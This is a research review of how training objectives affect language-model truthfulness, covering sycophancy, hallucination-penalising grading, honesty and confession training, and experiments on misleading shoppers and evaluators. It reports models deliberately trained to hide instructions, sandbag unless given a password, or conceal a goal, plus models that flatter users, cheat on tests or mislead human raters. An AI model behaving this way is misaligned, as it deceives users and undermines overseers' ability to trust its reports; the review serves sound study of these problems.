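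Business analysis is harder to check. A firm can check a forecast of next quarter's sales within months, but advice to enter a new market may take years to prove wrong, and by then many other things will have changed. The person who commissions the analysis may also want support for a decision already made. A flattering answer then benefits the manager who chose the provider but harms the firm.

People who can't check a model's answers might still benefit from the customers who can. A provider that sells the same model to software companies and to the public may find it cheaper to make the model careful everywhere than to maintain two standards. But the provider could also train that model to give correct code and pleasing health advice, since it can score the two kinds of answer differently. The optimistic case therefore depends on honesty carrying over from one subject to another, and on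 customers choosing the more accurate system.

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) that people could be far more confident that an AI system seeks and reports the truth than they usually can be about a person, because developers can control what the AI has seen. An economist who claims that her method would have predicted the 2008 financial crisis already knows that it happened. A developer could test whether a model trained only on earlier text predicts the crisis, then repeat the test with thousands of questions and many training methods.

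Finnveden argues that a system that keeps answering unseen questions correctly is probably reporting the truth without much bias. People could then give it investigations that they hesitate to give one another for fear of being deceived. He also hopes that reasoning methods that work on questions with known answers will help on questions whose answers are unknown. He cautions that some of this would require significant progress on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

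A good record on neutral questions is weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that affect the developer. A system could forecast elections fairly and still give soothing answers about its developer. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators compare a system's answers to pairs of similar questions, only one of which touches on the developer's commercial interests. If the system were more evasive or relied on very different sources when answering that one, the evaluators could report a bias that customers would never have noticed themselves. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, such a report would reduce slant in the same way as customers discovering the truth.

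Finnveden also acknowledges a problem for his own side, which is that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true. A developer that improves whatever it can measure may make its system more persuasive before making it more reliable.

### Grading that rewards "I don't know"

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. This problem differs from flattery, since a false birthday would please nobody. Kalai and colleagues attribute it to how developers train and grade models, and they propose changing the grading.

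The problem begins in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make errors after this stage even if it learned from error-free text. They compare writing with a test in which the model judges whether statements are valid, when half are valid and half are false. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate on this test. For a birthday it has never seen, the model can only guess whether a given date is valid, so it gets about half of such questions wrong. If it writes a date itself, it will almost always be wrong.

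The number of facts that appear only once in the training text is a clue to how many are missing, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed others. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage of training. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text.

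Later training could remove these errors by teaching the model to admit when it doesn't know. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's own summary of the paper, concludes for this reason that hallucinations are not inevitable. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, says in a talk of the same name that this training could in principle reduce them to zero. A model could reach zero by answering very few questions, so the harder task is to make it answer when it knows and abstain when it doesn't.

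Most tests of AI models reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. When Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth could give "I don't know" some credit, but might still score it below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers compare models by these scores, so they may reject a change that makes a model more honest about its uncertainty.

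The proposed fix deducts points for errors. The grader chooses a confidence threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) A model that is 30% sure of an answer can expect 0.3 points for guessing under ordinary grading. Under the fix, it can expect 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, so it does better to abstain. If it were 80% sure, it would expect to gain 0.2 points by answering.

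No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since inventing what an acronym stands for does less harm than inventing the safe load of a lift. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work published in *Nature*, therefore recommend stating the penalty in the question. The model can then guess when errors are harmless and decline to answer when they are harmful, much as students do in exams that explain the marking.

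They tested how grading affects whether a simple safeguard is chosen. A model answered each question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Four models answered 4,326 factual questions with and without this check. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right without the check | Right with it | Wrong without the check | Wrong with it |
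|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed from a third to slightly over two thirds of the errors, but lowered every model's score on the usual measure of accuracy. When the questions included the scoring rules, the check raised every model's score. It did so even when errors carried no penalty, in which case the model used its second answer to help choose the better one instead of abstaining.

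Without the check, telling the models how answers were scored did not make them cautious enough. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They had not learned to estimate well how likely they were to be right, and an instruction could not fully make up for that. All four date from 2025, and newer models may be better calibrated.

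### Proper scoring rules

The penalty for errors applies the idea behind proper scoring rules to a system that must either answer or abstain. It tests only whether the system's confidence is above t, whereas a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score grades the stated probability. A model that is 30% sure has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if it says 30% and 0.57 if it says 90% (lower is better), so exaggerating its confidence worsens its expected score.

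The two kinds of score are closely related. Suppose a model gives an answer and a confidence level, and the grader calculates its score at every threshold t from 0 to 1, counting the model as abstaining when its confidence is below t. The model gets t points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which ranks its choices in the same way as deducting points for errors. Its average score across all thresholds is half a point, plus another half point if its answer is right, minus half its Brier score. A model can therefore raise its score by answering more questions correctly or by reporting confidence that better matches its accuracy.

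The first stage of training already uses a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic penalty on the next word. But a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only about the question it scores, which here is what word comes next, even when the text repeats a common mistake. Developers who want honest confidence about facts need a record of the facts to score answers against.

Developers have begun to use this kind of grading, at least when they report results. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, which gives a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. Under this score, guessing helps only when a model is more than 50% confident. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't give point values. Neither example shows that a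 company trains its models on such a score. A developer that was the only one to adopt it could still fall in rankings based on plain accuracy.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which benefits if people see hallucination as a fixable fault in shared tests. But readers can easily check their central calculation without trusting them. The researchers also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be, and that their three categories ignore how serious an error is.

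A more basic objection is that the grader needs to know the right answer. A mistaken answer key does more damage under this scheme than under ordinary grading. If a grader in 2000 had believed that ginkgo prevents dementia, a model that correctly answered "no" would have lost 3 points, whereas it would have scored zero under ordinary grading. It would have learned to abstain or to say "yes". The scheme also wouldn't penalise the selective quotation about dementia patients.

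### Training for honesty

Developers may be able to train honesty without knowing the right answer to every question, because a model can learn to report what it already represents as true. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in five situations where models gave false answers despite apparently representing the right ones. They ruled out training on the right answers in all five.

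Two of the situations used an ordinary version of Claude. In one, based on Ren and colleagues' benchmark, instructions such as "play a campaign worker" pushed it to lie. In the other, it gave wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seemed to want the information for something harmful. The researchers built the other three situations by training models to conceal things. One model followed a coded instruction and denied knowing about it, one did badly at mathematics unless the question contained a password, and one hid a goal it had been trained to have.

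The training examples were not directly related to these tests. In one, the model had instructions to play a car mechanic who downplays safety problems, and it had told a customer that a grinding noise from the brakes was normal. When the customer asked whether that advice was honest, the example answer was that it was not, and that the fault could be serious. In other examples, the model revealed deceptive instructions when a user asked about its goals.

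This training raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated material such as computer code had a clearly smaller effect, so disrupting the models' habit of lying does not fully explain the improvement. With the best combination, honesty was near or above 80% in three situations. It was lowest for the model with a hidden goal, at 36% with honesty training and 10% with prompting alone.

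Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own earlier statements were false. A model gave a randomly chosen lie a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest statement about 82% of the time without further training, and about 88% of the time with honesty training and prompting. Even models that had learned to lie about something often recognised the lie when they saw it quoted in a separate conversation.

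These results are encouraging because the training contained none of the facts the models had been hiding, so the models presumably became more accurate by reporting information they already had. The method can't correct errors a model has learned, though, such as the public's belief that ginkgo works.

Some of the improvement may also reflect similarity between the training and the tests. The researchers note that the training examples about deceptive instructions resemble the benchmark in which instructions push a model to lie. They had to know the truth to measure honesty, so they could not show that the training works on questions nobody can answer. They also did not test whether a model would learn to fool the lie detector if developers used it to set rewards. They report that Anthropic already uses similar training, but they give no figures for its effect on ordinary conversations.

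OpenAI researchers tried a related approach called confessions in December 2025. After a model answers, it writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards this account only for honesty, and the account doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheats on a programming test therefore keeps its reward for the test and gets a higher reward for admitting the cheating than for hiding it.

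The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 in this way. It often admitted misconduct it had left out of its main answer, and training modestly improved the honesty of its confessions. The method assumes that telling the truth is easier for the model than inventing a cover story that satisfies the judge. That is plausible when the judge can inspect the code, but less so when the judge has no way to check. Confessions also can't reveal a mistake the model hasn't detected, and they help a user only if the provider shows them to her or acts on them.

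### Feedback after the consequences

Raters could also give their verdict later, when they know how things turned out. Liang and colleagues, who had found that training for satisfaction made a shop assistant claim that products had features they lacked, tried this in a separate 2025 paper. The rater saw what happened after the purchase before rating the assistant's advice. A customer told that a television has the feature she wants would be less pleased with that advice after finding at home that it doesn't.

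Waiting for real consequences would make training slow, so Liang and colleagues had an AI simulate them. Models trained this way misled customers less than models trained on immediate ratings. In a study with human users, they were better at helping people achieve their goals and received higher satisfaction ratings. This supports the view that honesty and satisfaction conflict mainly when people judge too early.

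The idea is easy to apply to a shop, because the developer knows what each product can do. To simulate the results of taking ginkgo, the developer would already have to know whether it works. A simulator built in 2000 on the popular belief that it does would have shown the woman staying sharp into her eighties, and the rater would have rewarded the "yes" more confidently than before.

Feedback from real customers avoids that mistake when they can see the result. The woman with the capsules can't see it, so she benefits only if the honesty an AI learns from other people's complaints carries over to her question.

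## What experiments on training objectives show

Several groups have tested these arguments directly by training a model towards one goal and comparing its answers before and after. Depending on the experiment, false or harmful answers rose by less than one percentage point or by more than sixty, and in a few cases they fell. Some of the best-known figures also mean less than they seem to because of how the researchers got them.

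### Imitating text

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat popular mistakes. It has 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers thought this was because larger models are better at imitating what people write.

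Lin, Hilton and Evans deliberately made the test hard for GPT-3. They filtered some of the questions by discarding ones it consistently answered correctly, so its score of 58% is probably lower than it would have been without the filtering.

Later training weakened the finding about size. In 2022 OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, gave truthful and informative answers to these questions about twice as often as GPT-3 did. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) reports results for five models from 2024 on four tests, including TruthfulQA. Before any further training, the models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and the test. The smallest had 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's 175 billion. The TruthfulQA questions have been online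 since 2021, so newer models may have memorized some of the answers.

InstructGPT's improvement on TruthfulQA suggests that training on human approval doesn't always work against truth. Raters can recognise or look up many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and in those cases training on their approval can correct errors the model learned by imitating human text.

### Pleasing raters

The best-known early evidence that raters also reward agreement comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. They found sycophancy in five AI assistants, then looked for its cause in records of which answers people had preferred. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis accounted for its truthfulness and other qualities.

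Shapira and colleagues describe most of the evidence from those years as observational, and it often left unclear whether the reward model, the training that followed or both had made the assistants sycophantic. In 2026 they tried to separate these steps. They added a mistaken hint from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to factual questions. For each question they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

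They then tested whether these scores predicted how a model would behave when it wrote several answers to each question and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. This selection can have a strong effect. In an invented example, a model agrees with the user's mistake in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. If agreeing answers always score higher, the best of five answers will agree 83% of the time. If correcting answers always score higher, it will agree only 0.2% of the time.

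The experiment showed the same split. On questions where the reward model favoured agreement, choosing from more answers made the chosen answer more sycophantic. On the other questions, which were the majority, it made the chosen answer less sycophantic. Even so, a model that had been through full RLHF was more sycophantic across all the questions than the version from before RLHF.

These results connect the reward model's bias to the model's behaviour more directly than Sharma's did. But the answers came from a model instructed to agree or to correct, so they may differ from what it would have written without that instruction. Companies' private reward models may also be better than the public ones at recognising a sound correction.

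Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because they may believe the misconception in their question. This would fit the strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters, but it remains a conjecture.

They also worked out the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy, which is to subtract a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the ginkgo example, where "yes" earned 0.41 more than "no", the penalty would be 0.41, and the probability of "yes" would stay at 30% however much the developers trained the model. They proved this but did not test it in training, though they cite a 2024 experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. To apply the penalty, a developer has to know which of the users' beliefs are false and detect when an answer agrees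 with them, even if only by omission.

### Convincing people who are short of time

The evidence that people catch fewer of a model's errors after RLHF comes from experiments by Wen and colleagues on two 7-billion-parameter models. One read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. In one, the reward model had learned from people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, and in the other, from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two easiest tests, because the students who would judge the programs tended to try only two or three simple tests. Thirty-five people hired online then had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

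With the first reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. It rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the Chatbot Arena reward and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The models hardly became more accurate. After training with the first reward model, people's verdicts were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The reading model had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to stop contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs had become harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the students wrote.

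Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. The researchers used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it rated 86–88% of the examples as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it had to score an argument by how it sounded. When the researchers reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

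They then repaired the Chatbot Arena version by letting both the model and the reward model see the full stories. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%.

To find out which change mattered, they restored the shortened stories and kept the other changes. Accuracy then barely rose above chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the improvement. In their rerun of the original code, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It no longer did, which must be due to the newer model, the reasoning or one of the smaller repairs.

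The ICLR Blogposts critique has gaps too. The critics did not redo the setting that produced the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%, although they point out that its reward model also lacked the stories. They also ran no human study, and people might accept the repaired model's wrong answers, still 28% of the total, as readily as before. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, since about a third of its problems were cut short. Wen's group told the critics that the limited information was part of the design, because human judges often lack the full picture too, but the original paper doesn't mention this.

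The original figures are therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a model can usually see the document it is answering questions about. They are better evidence of what happens when a model can't find the right answer and the reward can't distinguish it from a wrong one. In that situation, the model learned to argue better without becoming more accurate, and it persuaded people who could have checked the story.

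Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often.

### Satisfying a shopper

In the simulated shop, Liang and colleagues varied what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest of three products had a feature the customer wanted. The customer would be happiest to hear that it did.

After training for immediate satisfaction, the small Llama model claimed more often that the feature was present. The rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8% when the feature was present, from 11.8% to 67.9% when it was missing (the rise mentioned earlier), and from 20.9% to 84.5% when the model's information didn't mention it.

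Suppose half of the products have the feature and the assistant knows which ones. Training would then have lowered the chance that a "yes" from the assistant was correct from 88% to 59%, which is not much better than the 50% chance a shopper would have assumed without the assistant.

Liang and colleagues estimated what the model represented as true from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question. These estimates suggested that the model still had information about the products that its claims no longer reflected, so in this report's terms, its honesty fell more than its knowledge did.

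Selective truths also became more common and more harmful. Before training, a selective truth harmed the customer's choice about as much as an unsupported claim did. After training, that harm nearly doubled, and selective truths became the most harmful of the four kinds of misleading language in the study.

The effect was much smaller outside the shop. The four kinds of misleading language became 27–58% more frequent in the shop, but 8–10% more frequent in 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of AI assistant, and 4–10% on political questions. Training for satisfaction seems to increase misleading language most where the satisfying answer differs most from the true one, as the researchers had arranged in the shop.

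An AI model did the grading, and it matched the majority verdict of human judges 70–90% of the time. But the judges often disagreed with one another about what counted as empty rhetoric or a vague qualifier. The claims about product features are more reliable, because the researchers knew what each product could do.

A model's behavior can also change without any training. Liang and colleagues told several commercial models to serve both the user and an institution with its own interests. Unsupported claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are old models, but the experiment shows that a company can change a model's objective with a paragraph of instructions.

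### Sounding warm

People often soften bad news to avoid hurting someone, so a model that learns to sound kind might learn to do the same. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbots' replies to sound more caring while keeping the content the same, and trained five models to imitate them. The models ranged from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. This is the only before-and-after training experiment here that includes a large commercial model.

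The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on questions about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the average rise was 7.4 points.

These figures are smaller than the ones in the headlines and in the paper's own summary, which reports a rise of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average gap between the warm and original models reaches the bottom of that range only when the user adds something to the question. It is 11.9 points when she says she is sad, 11 when she states a wrong belief, and 12.1 when she states a wrong belief while expressing an emotion. The upper end of the range presumably describes particular models under the worst conditions.

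Oxford's press release, by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026), also changes the unit from percentage points to percent, saying that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". A fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% is a drop of 10 percentage points, but a relative drop of 12.5%.

The average effect is still large for a change of tone. Ibrahim and colleagues also ruled out several other explanations. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so further training alone did not explain the effect. Warm answers were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points.

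Standard tests would not have revealed most of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on a broad exam and on school mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the exam. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer relying on those tests could have released a warm model without knowing that it gave worse medical answers.

This experiment tests imitation of a warm style, not RLHF. The rewriting was meant to preserve the content of each reply, but if it also softened some corrections, the models would have learned that too. All five models date from 2024, and a company could train a friendly chatbot for accuracy at the same time. The results show that training a model to be warm can reduce its accuracy when nothing is done to prevent this.

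### Winning sales, votes and likes

Businesses and political campaigns may care more about sales and votes than about ratings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to stay faithful to the source.

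The audience was another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and chose one. In the simpler training method, the writing model learned to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the second method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked 1,024 new messages of each type for faults. The results for the second method were as follows.

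| What the grader looked for | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Figures in speeches that the source lacks | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Figures in posts that the source lacks | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
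| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

The paper's summary reports these changes as relative increases, which makes them sound much bigger. Its most striking number, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is Qwen's increase from 1.66% to 4.79%. In a batch of 1,024 posts, that is a rise from about 17 posts with an unsupported figure to about 49. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but more than 95% of the posts still had no unsupported figure.

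The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to about 27. Chance could easily produce a difference of four. The summary also pairs this rise with a 6.3% gain in sales from the other training method, under which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. In both cases, no single trained model showed the trade-off that the summary describes.

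By contrast, training made Llama's social media posts more popular while the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Llama's share had started far higher than Qwen's and was still slightly higher after the fall.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined only by details such as age, sex, education and income. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose on average, but unsupported figures in speeches did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Qwen's posts again scored 4.79% after training, but the untrained model scored 2.70% this time, so the rise was 77% instead of 189%. Neither audience had influenced the untrained model, so the gap between its two scores suggests that differences of about one percentage point may be noise.

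The test for disinformation is also broader than its name suggests. It flags any figure that isn't in the source, even a true one. One trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article said at least 78, a small error compared with what most people mean by disinformation. A pitch that described a watch case as silicone, when the product description didn't mention silicone, is closer to a falsehood that would matter to a customer.

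People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which confirms that the training made them more appealing. The test doesn't show whether people preferred the deceptive descriptions, and no participant received a product that didn't match its description. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might be better informed and punish invented claims.

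### Changing people's minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained some models specifically to persuade. Across three experiments with 76,977 participants, they tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

Training increased the models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27%. These figures are relative, so a 51% increase would turn an 8-point shift in someone's opinion into a shift of about 12 points. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate.

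The researchers think the models became more persuasive by using their ability to find and present information quickly. This could explain why accuracy fell even if falsehoods don't persuade better than facts. In a hypothetical example, a model that usually makes ten claims in a conversation, nine of them true, learns to make thirty, of which only 75% are true. The listener then hears more than twice as many true claims, but seven or eight false ones instead of one. In the 2026 contests against debaters, false claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, so rewarding persuasion alone would do little to discourage them.

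These experiments are far larger than the others and measured real people's opinions. They are most relevant to systems set up to persuade, such as a campaign's chatbot. A general assistant might never be rewarded directly for persuading people, although a company that trained it to make sales or prevent cancellations would be doing something similar.

### How the objectives compare

The experiments measured different things, so their figures can't be ranked on a single scale. The table gives the main result for each objective and the models it came from.

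| What training rewarded | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text (TruthfulQA) | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Truthful on 58% of questions, against 94% for people |
| Approval, with the story missing or cut short (Wen and colleagues) | 7 billion | People accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% |
| Approval, with the full story (ICLR Blogposts) | Llama 3.1 | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |
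| Immediate satisfaction (Liang and colleagues) | 8 billion | False claims about missing features rose from 11.8% to 67.9% |
| A warm style (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 8 billion up to GPT-4o | Errors rose by 7.4 points on average, and by about 12 with a sad user |
| Winning an audience (El and Zou) | 8 billion | Posts with unsupported figures rose from 1.66% to 4.79% in Qwen and fell from 7.78% to 5.53% in Llama |
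| Persuasion (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 19 models | Accuracy fell where persuasiveness rose |

Truthfulness fell most clearly when training rewarded satisfaction or persuasion without checking accuracy. Training for a warm style also reduced it, but by less. The evidence that training to win an audience reduces truthfulness is weaker, since most of the changes were small and some went the other way. The effect of rewarding approval varied. It improved on imitation for InstructGPT, and it raised accuracy in the repaired reading experiment, where the reward model could compare each argument with the story. It did harm where the reward model had nothing to compare the argument with, or where the pleasing answer was false.

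The largest effects come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards, so a leading model trained in the same way might not make false claims about two thirds of missing features. But size alone might not solve the problem, because warmth training made GPT-4o less accurate too. Shapira's analysis predicts that a model that is more confident in its facts should be harder to move away from them, but Liang's shop assistant gave false answers even when it was given the product information.

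Commercial developers also combine several objectives, and a reward for correct answers may offset some of the damage done by a reward for pleasing ones. Two of these experiments included comparison models trained for something other than approval or warmth. Wen's models became more accurate when they were rewarded for correctness, and Ibrahim's cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better. Both results suggest that developers can keep training a model without making it less truthful, as long as the training doesn't favour pleasing answers over correct ones.

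## What users choose and what providers build

Companies decide what to train for partly by watching their customers, whose responses are inconsistent. People say in surveys that they want truthful AI, but in experiments they give better ratings to AI that takes their side. Yet when an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter people too openly, users complained and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

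### How often AI takes the user's side

Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University measured how often AI approves of what people have done or plan to do. Their study, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, between March and August 2025.

One test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or newspaper columnists had already answered. According to the paper's summary, AI approved of users' actions "49% more often" than people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats "49 percent" in its text but correctly uses percentage points in a picture caption. A table in an earlier version of the study shows that people approved in 39.1% of cases and the models in 77% to 94%, or about 87% on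 average. The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people, a gap of about 48 percentage points, and reading the figure as an ordinary percentage understates the effect.

These rates cover only the answers that clearly took a side. An AI grader sorted the answers, and the researchers excluded those it labelled neutral or only implicitly approving, because human checkers often disagreed about them. That removed more than half of every model's answers and more than two thirds of the human ones. If the table's figures are recalculated to include every answer, the models openly approved about 25% of the time on average, compared with 12% for people. The gap in open disapproval was larger, at 3% for the models and 19% for people.

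Most of the human answers were the most popular replies on Reddit, which may be blunter than good advice. The comparison shows that AI is gentler than those replies, but it can't show how much gentler AI is than it should be.

A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose top reply blamed the writer. The models took the writer's side in 51% of them, ranging from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Qwen. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The top reply explained that visitors were expected to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". Because the test included only writers whom people had blamed, it can't show how often models blame someone who did nothing wrong.

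### Trust, return and apology

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people chatted with a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. Half got a version instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half got one instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

People who talked to the approving version rated how right they had been about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single reply. When participants wrote messages to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

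Participants still rated the approving answers 9–15% higher in quality and had more trust in the AI that gave them. They were also 13% more willing to use it again. Neither giving the replies a machine-like tone nor telling participants that an AI had written them weakened the effect on their judgment. Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

The experiments support a narrower claim, because they compared the approving AI with one that always found fault. In the live chats, the researchers deliberately asked about conflicts in which either side might have had a point. The critical AI condemned people without knowing whether they deserved it, so it was no more truthful than the approving one. The result shows that people prefer hearing that they were right to hearing that they were wrong, but not that they prefer falsehoods. The imagined conflicts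 are better evidence of that, since Reddit users had at least judged the person to be at fault. The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral version to compare, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people chose between a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking a side, and one that questioned the user's views. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic chatbot, but about 45% preferred one of the other two. Those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say they chose it because it gave the most objective advice.

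The same researchers also tested whether flattery loses its appeal. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal topic with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and they consistently found it more helpful than the other chatbot users found theirs. They also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. They showed no sign of tiring of the chatbot, though three weeks is too short to show what happens over years.

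### What people say they want

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Two smaller experiments by the researchers who ran the three-week study showed a similar contrast between what people said they wanted and what they liked. People said they valued practical information about equally from AI and from those close to them, but wanted much less emotional support from AI. Other participants, who tried the chatbots, rated the sycophantic one higher than the neutral one for emotional support and about the same for information, so its appeal came mainly from emotional support.

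Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the first to put accuracy first and disagree respectfully when appropriate. They gave the second no special instructions about its manner. They told the third to be supportive and criticise gently, and the fourth to agree with the user even if that made its answers less accurate. Two hundred people each discussed three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of these versions.

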